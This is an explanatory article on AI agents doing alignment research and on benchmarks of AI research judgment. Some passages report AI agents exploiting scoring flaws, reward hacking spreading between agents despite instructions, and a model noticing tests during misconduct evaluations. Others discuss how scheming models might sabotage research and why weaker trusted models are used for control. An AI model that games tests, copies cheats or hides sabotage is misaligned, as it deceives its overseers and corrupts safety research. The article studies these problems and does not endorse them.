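In the main test, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies was better. The teacher had about 0.5 billion weights and the student about 4 billion. Both are small by current standards, so a training run took less than two hours and the agents could try many ideas.

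### From 0.23 to 0.97

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached 0.23. In the example above, the student would get 64.6% of answers right. The agents reached 0.97, or 79.4% in the example, after a combined 800 hours of work. They cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 for each hour an agent worked.

Each agent had its own workspace, which did not contain the correct answers, and sent its predictions to a server that returned a score. The agents came up with ideas, ran experiments, analyzed the results, and shared findings and code with one another.

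Some of the agents' methods were simple. In one, the student learned first from the half of the examples on which the teacher was most confident, then from all of them in smaller steps. This scored 0.68, nearly three times the human result. Another method, which scored 0.78, repeatedly estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong about each example, corrected the labels and retrained the student. Wen and colleagues could still understand all the methods, and checking them took much less time than inventing them would have.

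### Was the human baseline fair?

The comparison favors the agents in several ways. The researchers only tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' working code to start from. The agents also worked longer. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total.

The agents won without spending much more money, though. Safety researchers who took part in a follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), earned $150 an hour. At that rate, 112 hours would cost $16,800 before computing, close to the agents' $18,000.

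The agents could ask for a score as often as they liked. When scores are noisy, the highest of many is partly due to luck, so 0.97 is probably a little too high. But luck is very unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the best method also did well on a new set of math problems.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call the study a "bounded human comparison" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* A harder test would give experts the same hours and freedom to invent as the agents. Still, 0.23 may not be unusually poor for people. EleutherAI tried several ways to improve on the original method, and only one showed possible signs of helping consistently, though its models and tasks differed from the study's.

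### What people still supplied

People chose the problem, the models, the data and the scoring method. They also removed patterns that would give answers away. For instance, in a test where models judged whether code was correct, people included equal numbers of right and wrong solutions at each difficulty level, so that the models couldn't guess the answer from difficulty alone.

The researchers also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. For example, one agent was to use tools for examining a model's internals, and another was to change how much weight each training example received. A second team of nine agents had no starting directions and soon settled on a few similar ideas.

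To track this, Wen and colleagues sorted the ideas into 11 families and calculated the entropy, a standard measure of variety:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of agents working in a given family. If nine agents each work in a different family, *H* is about 3.2 bits. If they split evenly among three families, it is 1.6, and if they all work in one, it is 0. Variety collapsed quickly in the team without directions but persisted in the team with them.

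Even so, the team without directions scored a little under 0.7, almost three times the human result. So about three fifths of the agents' lead over the researchers didn't depend on the directions. This estimate is rough because it is based on one team of each kind.

Agents did worse with more detailed guidance. When Wen and colleagues prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, agents rushed untested ideas into full training, whereas without those steps they usually ran a small experiment first. Agents also did badly when they had to choose from a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, partly because the list leaned heavily toward a few approaches. These observations come from development runs, not from a controlled comparison.

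### New data and a production model

A method that works on one set of data may only exploit its quirks. Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the best methods from the chat task on math and code, changing the settings where needed but not the methods themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, and that the code score was still about double the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code, because it relied on the student's own guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

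The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training systems. The 0.5-point improvement was within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method, which scored 0.78. Nobody has reported results for the 0.97 method at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect the method failed because they drew out the large model's own opinions too crudely, so this failure is weak evidence about the other methods.

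Some agents raised their scores by exploiting flaws in the data or the scoring, without solving the problem. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they fixed one flaw, the agents found others. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

### Ten more alignment failures

Chen and colleagues applied the same approach to ten kinds of misbehavior that researchers already had tests for, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier research and spent up to 48 hours devising ways to train it out of a small model. Three to five standard tests measured each kind of misbehavior, and the agents never saw the questions.

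On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured what fraction of the distance to a perfect result a method had covered. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when progress is uneven. A method that covers 0.9 on one benchmark and 0.1 on another scores 0.3, rather than the ordinary average of 0.5. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

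The agents improved on all ten faults. Their top methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't known about, and the methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. The agents outperformed the best human method on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
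|---|---|---|
| People | Two of the authors | 28 researchers, averaging 2.5 years in AI safety |
| Their task | Tune four published methods | Propose a new method |
| Their time | Seven days | Up to eight hours each |
| Could they revise after seeing a score? | Yes | No |
| Agents | Nine, for 800 hours in total | Five per fault, for up to 48 hours each |
| Could the agents revise? | Yes | Yes |

So far, no group of people has been both free to invent and able to learn from scores. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat their human group as a direct comparison. They also note that the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of 2 points, the top-scoring one would look about 5 points better than it was.

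Their trial on a commercial model went better than the earlier one. They had agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% in an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the agents had been trying to raise the model's score on that audit, so the result doesn't show that the model was nearly as safe in other respects.

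### Does the bottleneck move to designing tests?

Wen and colleagues argue that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from coming up with and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work to improve on without just learning to beat the test. Some of their results support this. They prepared three datasets but could use only the chat data for the agents' main search. On the other two, the agents found several ways to score well without using the weak teacher or the strong student's abilities. Chen and colleagues found that methods developed against a single benchmark didn't carry over to other tests.

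Neither study measured how people divided their hours between designing tests and having ideas. Wen and colleagues also picked a problem that already had a good metric, which is unusual in alignment research. They showed that evaluation becomes the main difficulty once agents can easily search for a higher score, but not that it limits the field as a whole, where many problems have no metric to improve.

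Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new and rare kinds of misbehavior have no benchmark. Other kinds may appear only after an agent has been working for days. The agents in their study could try many ideas because each needed only about 30 minutes of training, but if one test took three days, a 48-hour search would end before the first result. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

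AI systems might also take over designing evaluations, but there are signs that this will be harder. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that people were still crucial, particularly in coming up with ideas. It also found that current agents were not good enough at finding where an AI system had cheated.

Agents have done much worse without a score to guide them. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and $3,000 to spend on model use. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors firmly rejected both results. This is early evidence, since the study covered only two papers and the reviewers knew they were judging an AI's work. But the same model had outdone 28 researchers when it had benchmarks to work toward.

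### Taste or diversity?

Anthropic argues that a large volume of ideas might make up for the research taste that critics of automated research often say AI models lack. If experiments are cheap, agents can find by chance the directions a researcher with better taste would have chosen, and may succeed in directions she would have abandoned. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the agents' successful directions to fail. They suggest that if taste just means picking directions that turn out well, researchers may need only a diverse set of directions.

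Their results support this only in part. Trying more varied ideas did seem to help, but the variety came from people. Without directions, the agents drifted toward the same few approaches, and the ideas Claude listed also clustered around them. Writing nine vague suggestions takes little time and probably no rare talent, but the agents had failed to come up with that variety themselves.

The agents also used some research judgment, testing ideas with small experiments before committing more resources to them. Wen and colleagues also discuss evolutionary search, which keeps and alters ideas according to their scores. It can maintain plenty of variety, but it may drop a promising idea after one bad score. An agent can read the training records, see that a setting was wrong and try again. Wen and colleagues recommend working on agents that do this instead of on evolutionary search, which suggests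 that diversity alone isn't enough.

In Chen and colleagues' larger comparison, 30 runs that started from a specific human idea did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, and more varied ideas weren't associated with higher scores. On the problem of giving in to users' false beliefs, scores rose even though 98% of the agents' methods were of the same general type.

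Differences between the two studies could explain this. Chen and colleagues used a newer model, and their agents began by surveying the literature, which may have served the same purpose as the human directions. Their agents could also build on many published solutions to the problems they were given.

Scannell and Bosley's model of drug discovery suggests a simpler interpretation. In that model, cheap trials can replace judgment only when the screening test is good. In both studies, the test was good enough to pick out methods that often worked elsewhere, so it mattered less who had suggested them. But the researchers needed taste to choose the problem and build the test, and neither study tried leaving either task to the agents.

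### Cheating that spreads between agents

In both studies the agents shared their findings and code, which probably helped. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum in one run, the score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. But agents can also pick up bad methods from one another.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade using tricks to pass the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated anyway.

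Other agents worked in teams and could see their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats deterred only some agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

Cheating could carry over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% and 32%). A warning from an honest agent helped much more if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. 20% of warned agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% when it showed the cheat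 as accepted.

Vaid suggests that agents may treat acceptance as permission, or may copy a cheat because it shows them how to pass. The second explanation is especially plausible here because no honest method could pass the test. In the weak-to-strong problem, honest methods could score very well, so cheating might spread less. But a high score for a method that exploits a flaw works much like an "accepted" label, and every agent on the forum can read about the method. One agent's mistakes could then appear in the work of all of them, which is the kind of overlap that Bowkis and colleagues fear in a safety assessment.

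Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and models differ a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid warns against relying on this result, because another 2026 study found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. In Chen and colleagues' study, a monitor caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Two thirds of the agents it caught had only resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

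### Research at Anthropic is moving faster

These experiments show what agents can do on problems that researchers have prepared for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead examines how much AI speeds up the ordinary work of an AI company. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data.

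METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is an index combining many benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain it.

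Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to messier work.

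If AI doubles the pace of progress, it must speed up the researchers by much more, argues Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from better methods as well as from more computing power for training. Suppose each used to supply half of it. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast for the total to double. To find better methods, researchers also need computing power for experiments, so Cotra uses a simple model in which the two inputs count equally:

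rate of finding better methods = √(research labor × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling this rate takes 9 times as much labor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times, and perhaps 10 once she accounts for good ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about 12 times.

The answer depends heavily on how well labor can replace computing power. If the two combined as a harmonic mean, which Jones thinks is roughly true for teams in a typical field, even unlimited labor could only double the rate of progress. Tripling it would also require more computing power for experiments.

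METR's figures measure how fast models are becoming more capable, not progress in making them safe. METR also found that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

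## How good is AI at choosing and designing experiments?

On the weak-to-strong problem, AI agents found much better methods than the researchers had, but people chose the problem and built the test. Both tasks take research judgment, which several groups have tried to measure in AI models.

Judgment includes choosing problems, designing experiments, predicting how they will turn out, and interpreting the results. Prediction is included because nobody needs to run an experiment whose result is already clear. A model can be good at one of these skills and poor at another, and most studies measure only one or two.

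### Separating design from coding

A model that writes code quickly can do well on a research task with badly chosen experiments, just by running a lot of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) prevents this by dividing the work between two AI agents. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words but can't write or run the code for them. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiments on a single graphics processor, and reports the results. A run ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

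The eight tasks come from AI development, such as selecting training data for a language model or making a model resist malicious prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so models can't learn the answers in training. They tested 20 models and recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts directed the same Coder under the same limits, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

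The main measure is how far good design stretches the processor time:

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed to reach a score / hours the model needed to reach the same score

The multiplier is the time the expert takes to reach a given score divided by the time the model takes, where the score is the worse of their two final scores. If the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours and the model reaches that score in 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If a weaker model takes all 40 hours to reach a score the expert had after 4, its multiplier is 4/40, or 0.1.

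GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mostly because there are only eight tasks and results vary widely between them. Opus 5.5 probably designs experiments of this kind more efficiently than the best experts did, though by how much is unclear. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

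### Quicker results, but not much better ones

The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since. The models' final scores, which don't account for how long a model took, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

Both trends can hold if the last part of an improvement takes most of the time. Suppose the expert scores 0.9 after 10 hours and needs another 30 to reach 1. A model that scores 0.9 after 40 hours has a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25. A slightly better model that scores 1 after 40 hours has a multiplier of 40/40, or 1. Its score is 11% higher, but its multiplier is four times as high. The three-month doubling therefore means that models match the experts' results much sooner, but their best results need not be improving at the same rate.

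Reaching a result sooner still matters if computing power for experiments limits the pace of research. In Cotra's simple model, which gives labor and computing power equal weight, a multiplier of 2.3 would make the search for better methods about 1.5 times as fast (√2.3). This estimate is rough because AI companies run many large experiments at once, while TasteVal measures small ones run one after another. Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, where it moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast.

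An AI model with web access also judged the originality of 540 of the models' submissions, sorting them by whether they followed an existing recipe, combined published parts, changed a part, or contained something new. It found nothing new in any of them, or in the experts' submissions, 72% of which combined published parts. The tasks seem to reward sensible combinations, so they can't show whether models are worse than people at inventing.

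Every task also came with a reliable score, which researchers on real problems often lack. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that hid both the scores and how they were calculated. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts had seen their own scores. Without scores, both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data similar to what it predicted the hidden data would be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and the resulting tests were often poor predictors of the real score.

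### Experiments that leave the question open

Models in TasteVal worked on problems people gave them, whereas *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) let models decide what to test. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once alone and once as a team of copies. They ranked the five and gave the probability that each would pass a threshold they had set. Two other agents then ran all the experiments, including those ranked last, and three AI models judged the results.

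The judges found 194 of the 415 proposed experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these, or 18% of all the proposals, also went beyond the paper and were not obvious. Most of the others checked one of the paper's claims or extended it in a way many researchers would think of. The models also tended to propose similar experiments. For one paper, all four larger models proposed the same check first, whether they worked alone or in a team.

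Models working alone still produced sound, valuable and new experiments for roughly $8 each, including the cost of running them. That could add a lot to a field where few people have time to check new papers. Kanke did not compare the models with human researchers. AI models supplied all the labels, and two of the three judges were also among the models that proposed experiments.

Larger and smaller models differed most clearly in how often their experiments were informative. GPT-6 Luna, a small model, designed sound experiments as often as GPT-6.1 Sol, a larger one from the same company. But AI reviewers thought the evidence was informative about the hypothesis in only 38% of Luna's sound experiments, compared with 74% of Sol's. The same agents wrote the code for both, so poor coding by Luna can't explain the gap. A laboratory that gave this work to the weaker model would need about twice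 as many sound experiments to get the same number of informative results.

### Telling a result from noise

Interpretation is harder to score, and most of the evidence comes from reading what the models did. In the TasteVal transcripts, the best experts first ran the same training several times to see how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that the models are worse than the experts at judging whether a result means anything.

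This did little harm in TasteVal, where a reliable score on new data corrected many mistakes. It could do more harm in a safety assessment, where a researcher has to decide what a result means without a final score to check against.

A simple pass or fail can also mislead. In Kanke's study, four agents or teams working on one paper tested nearly the same claim, that a model's own errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. The reviewers read all four results as support for the claim, but only three experiments passed. Those three required a difference of 5 percentage points, while the fourth failed because it required 8. Across the study, the reviewers learned something from half of the sound experiments that failed, and judged a fifth of those that passed to be inconclusive.

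### Predicting which idea will work

If a model can predict results well, researchers can use it to discard weak ideas before spending money on them. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested a model's predictions in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. The model read a description of both ideas and predicted which had scored better on a set of benchmarks.

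Ordinary models, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even when they could search earlier papers. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs. With the same search tool, the trained model got 77% of 1,585 newer pairs right. They also gave each of 45 difficult pairs to five experts in language processing and took the majority's answer.

| Who predicted | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
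|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterward | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained model | 29 | 64.4% |

The experts did no better than chance. A difference of seven pairs could be partly luck, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair. But the trained model also did fairly well on unpublished ideas, getting 63.6% correct. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference to its accuracy.

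Later work suggests that training on past results matters more than model size. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained a model with only 8 billion weights on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It picked the more successful idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the much more capable GPT-5. Models seem able to learn this kind of prediction wherever thousands of earlier results exist, but new research areas won't have them.

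Predicting an experiment's actual score is harder. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal and the earlier results from the same run. The best models closed about half the gap between a naive guess that repeats the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030, so this skill seems to be improving much more slowly than the compute multiplier.

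Models also gain little from having designed an experiment themselves. Kanke graded their forecasts with the Brier score, the average of

(*forecast probability* − *outcome*)²

where the outcome is 1 if the experiment passed and 0 if it failed. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the experiment passes and 0.64 if it fails, so lower is better. Forecasting the average pass rate for every experiment gave 0.240, and the agents scored 0.192. But a fresh copy of the same model, which had read only the paper and the proposals, did about as well. All the agent's searching and planning had not measurably improved its forecasts.

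Even a perfect forecaster would not know which experiments are worth running. An experiment with a predictable result teaches little, and predicting which method will win on a benchmark doesn't show whether the benchmark measures anything important.

### Ideas that looked better on paper

Human reviewers also have trouble judging untested ideas. In an earlier study, reviewers rated an AI model's research ideas as more novel than those of experts. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly gave each of 43 researchers one of these ideas to carry out. Each idea came from either an expert or an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers weren't told which. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could adjust details such as the choice of data but not the main method. Other experts then reviewed the projects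 without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Experts' ideas before | Experts' ideas after | AI's ideas before | AI's ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas lost their lead on every measure. Their scores fell more than those of the experts' ideas, and the difference was statistically significant. They ended up slightly below the experts' ideas, but that gap could be due to chance when each idea is treated as a single data point. The researchers spent less time on the AI's ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the experts' ideas, though reviewers rated the code quality the same.

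Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so the size of its drop is a poor guide to current models. The more lasting result is that reviewers' scores before the experiments were only weakly related to the scores afterward. Among the AI's ideas, those that had seemed more exciting beforehand tended to seem less exciting afterward. A benchmark that relies on experts' opinions of untested proposals has the same weakness.

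Using AI reviewers doesn't solve the problem. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a major machine learning conference and compared models' opinions with the soundness scores given by human reviewers. According to Kanke, the models were strongly biased toward approval. That bias would make them little help in narrowing down a long list of proposals.

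### Choosing among directions

AI companies have been slower to let agents decide what to work on than to give them the work itself. METR examined the use of agents inside four leading AI labs in February and March 2026. Kanke reports that it saw no sign that any of the labs let agents decide what to research or how to spend the budget. This doesn't establish whether the agents could have made those decisions, and the labs have released much stronger models since.

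Kanke's own results give some reason for caution, because the agents' rankings of experiments added little to the order in which they had thought of them. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the one the judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent had written down first did about as well, and agents usually wrote down obvious ideas first. The agents may have had little reason to rank carefully, since they knew that every experiment would run regardless of rank.

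*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers rated higher. The researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale and about which the researchers felt confident. Other researchers chose the higher-rated proposal about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and several other leading models were close to chance.

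Before the discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. The benchmark therefore covers unusually clear cases, and on typical proposals researchers may not agree on an answer for a model to learn. With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about plus or minus 10 percentage points. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, when the two proposals answered different questions, which is closer to setting an agenda than choosing between two answers to the same question.

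In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tested whether models would choose the next steps that scientists had recommended in their own papers. Models chose between the recommended direction and a plausible one from a similar paper, and had to give the same answer when the order of the two was switched. Eight models agreed with the scientists in 45% to 67.5% of 80 cases, where random choices would give 25%. People in a small pilot, who saw only one order, chose the scientists' direction 61% of the time. Trehan and Chopra treat the scientists' choice as a reference point rather than the right answer, because a researcher may recommend whatever her laboratory is equipped to do.

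### Does matching later papers show good judgment?

One way to judge research proposals without asking for opinions is to compare them with what researchers do next. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. The models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the team compared with papers from January to August 2026.

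An AI judge broke each proposal and paper into parts, including the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan, and looked for matches. Rare matches counted for more, with the weight

*w* = −log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of 2026 papers that match another 2026 paper on that part. In machine learning systems, 28% of papers shared a problem with another paper but only 4% shared an approach, so a matching approach counted about two and a half times as much. The human level is the score that the 2026 papers get when compared with one another.

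On average, the models reached only 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on the papers they cited. They were much better at identifying problems that researchers went on to study than at proposing the approaches those researchers used. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals helped only a little, which is evidence against the hope that enough varied ideas can replace taste.

The table compares two of the models. The match figures are for machine learning systems, in runs where the models had no assigned topic. The ratings come from human reviewers and cover all four areas.

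| | Papers matched on problem | Matched on approach | Reviewers' overall rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28.3% | 4.0% | 49.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.1% | 0.8% | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.0% | 0.2% | 46.9 |

Llama 4 Scout matched the most ideas, but reviewers rated its proposals lowest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few, but its proposals received a rating close to that of the published papers. If matching measured good judgment, Llama 4 Scout should have received the higher rating. A model may match more papers because it proposes unimaginative ideas that many people were already planning to pursue.

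Zhong and colleagues defend the measure by pointing out that reviewers thought unmatched proposals were less likely to succeed. Reviewers rated these proposals' chance of success 26 points below that of the unmatched papers, while the gap for matched proposals was 15 points. But the gap in overall rating was about 11 points in both groups. Reviewers also correctly suspected an AI author in 86% of cases, so hiding the source may not have prevented bias. Si and colleagues also showed how unreliable expectations of success can be.

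The comparison also favors people. Researchers usually publish the projects that worked, whereas nobody had tried the models' proposals, and the 2026 papers could draw on events and discoveries from that year. A community's choices also depend on money and fashion as well as merit. John Goodenough's theory of magnetism went almost unused for forty years, so a model that had proposed it in 1954 would have matched very little published work. IdeaTaste is good evidence that the models' proposals differ from those of human researchers, but much weaker evidence that they are worse. None of the six models was among the most capable of late 2026.

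Citations have similar problems as a measure of taste. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which of two papers from the same field and period would receive more citations, and it was right about 83% of the time. Since citations partly reflect fame and fashion, the model may have learned to predict popularity rather than merit.

### Insight on problems that people posed

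AI's 2026 results in mathematics show that a model can have excellent ideas about a problem without having chosen it. On October 6, OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model mostly had to find general arguments instead of searching for one exception. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing.

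Mathematicians found some of these proofs original. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a technique he had borrowed from another branch of mathematics and used in unexpected places. The model used it to solve two very different problems, and he calls the solutions "deeply creative." It is too early to know whether the proofs are insights in the sense that they change what other researchers do. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them.

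The most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it on November 20. He found the proof with Claude and wrote it as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified every step with several checkers. Alpöge's expertise played a large part, because he guided Claude through repeated attempts. By contrast, almost all of OpenAI's October results came from a simple prompt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

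No model in these cases had to decide that the question was worth asking. The person who finds a great problem need not be the one who solves it; Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859 and never proved it. Even preparing a list of problems can take a lot of judgment. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, some of them ambiguous. Thomas Bloom collected them on a website and worked out the most sensible version of each unclear one (Quanta Magazine, 2026). He hoped that solving the obscure problems would leave a core of interesting, difficult questions.

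Measures of AI's progress in mathematics also rely on problems prepared in advance. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from METR, counts solutions to problems on existing lists, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and warns that the value of AI's contributions is hard to quantify. Such a count doesn't measure whether models can ask good new questions.

A long proof requires many smaller choices, such as which intermediate result to try next, and OpenAI's model made most of these without help. So models can evidently choose problems well when the choices serve a fixed goal. In mathematics they can also check whether a choice helped, because a proof either works or fails. A researcher deciding what a whole field should study next has no fixed goal or clear test, and may wait decades to find out whether she was right.

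## Which safety tasks could go to weaker, more trusted models?

Most steps in a safety project are less open-ended than deciding what a field should study next. They include grading thousands of answers, rerunning experiments and keeping records, and a small AI model may be good enough for that work. Small models are cheap, and using them may also reduce the risk of sabotage. A scheming model, which has hidden goals of its own, could sabotage research that might expose it. A **trusted model** is one whose developers are confident that it is not scheming, usually because it is too weak to do so.

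### Why weakness helps

To sabotage a study unnoticed, a model would have to work out which result suited its goals, alter the work to produce that result, leave no trace in its code or notes, and give consistent answers when asked about it. A weak model would probably make a mistake in at least one of these steps. If a plan has five steps, a model with a 50% chance of getting through each one unnoticed would succeed about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), while a model with a 95% chance at each step would succeed 77% of the time.

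Developers can judge that a model lacks this ability without knowing what its goals are, which is useful because tests of how a model would behave are easy to distort. When researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2025, chances to commit blackmail and other serious misconduct, it repeatedly wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic therefore doesn't trust the results to show what the model would do in a real situation, as it explains in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

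But a small model isn't necessarily weak. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model performed about as well on tests of dangerous abilities as Claude Sonnet 4, which belongs to a larger class of models. Developers who trust a small model because it is weak have to make that case again for its successor.

This kind of trust also covers only some of what can go wrong. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argues that the company's models from summer 2025 posed no significant risk of sabotage. For Claude Opus 4, the argument is strong for harm that requires long, reliable and hidden work, but weaker for one-off actions. The report doesn't cover Haiku 4.5. It also leaves out flattery of users and code that passes a test without solving the problem, both of which can ruin a research project.

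### A false tip to the police

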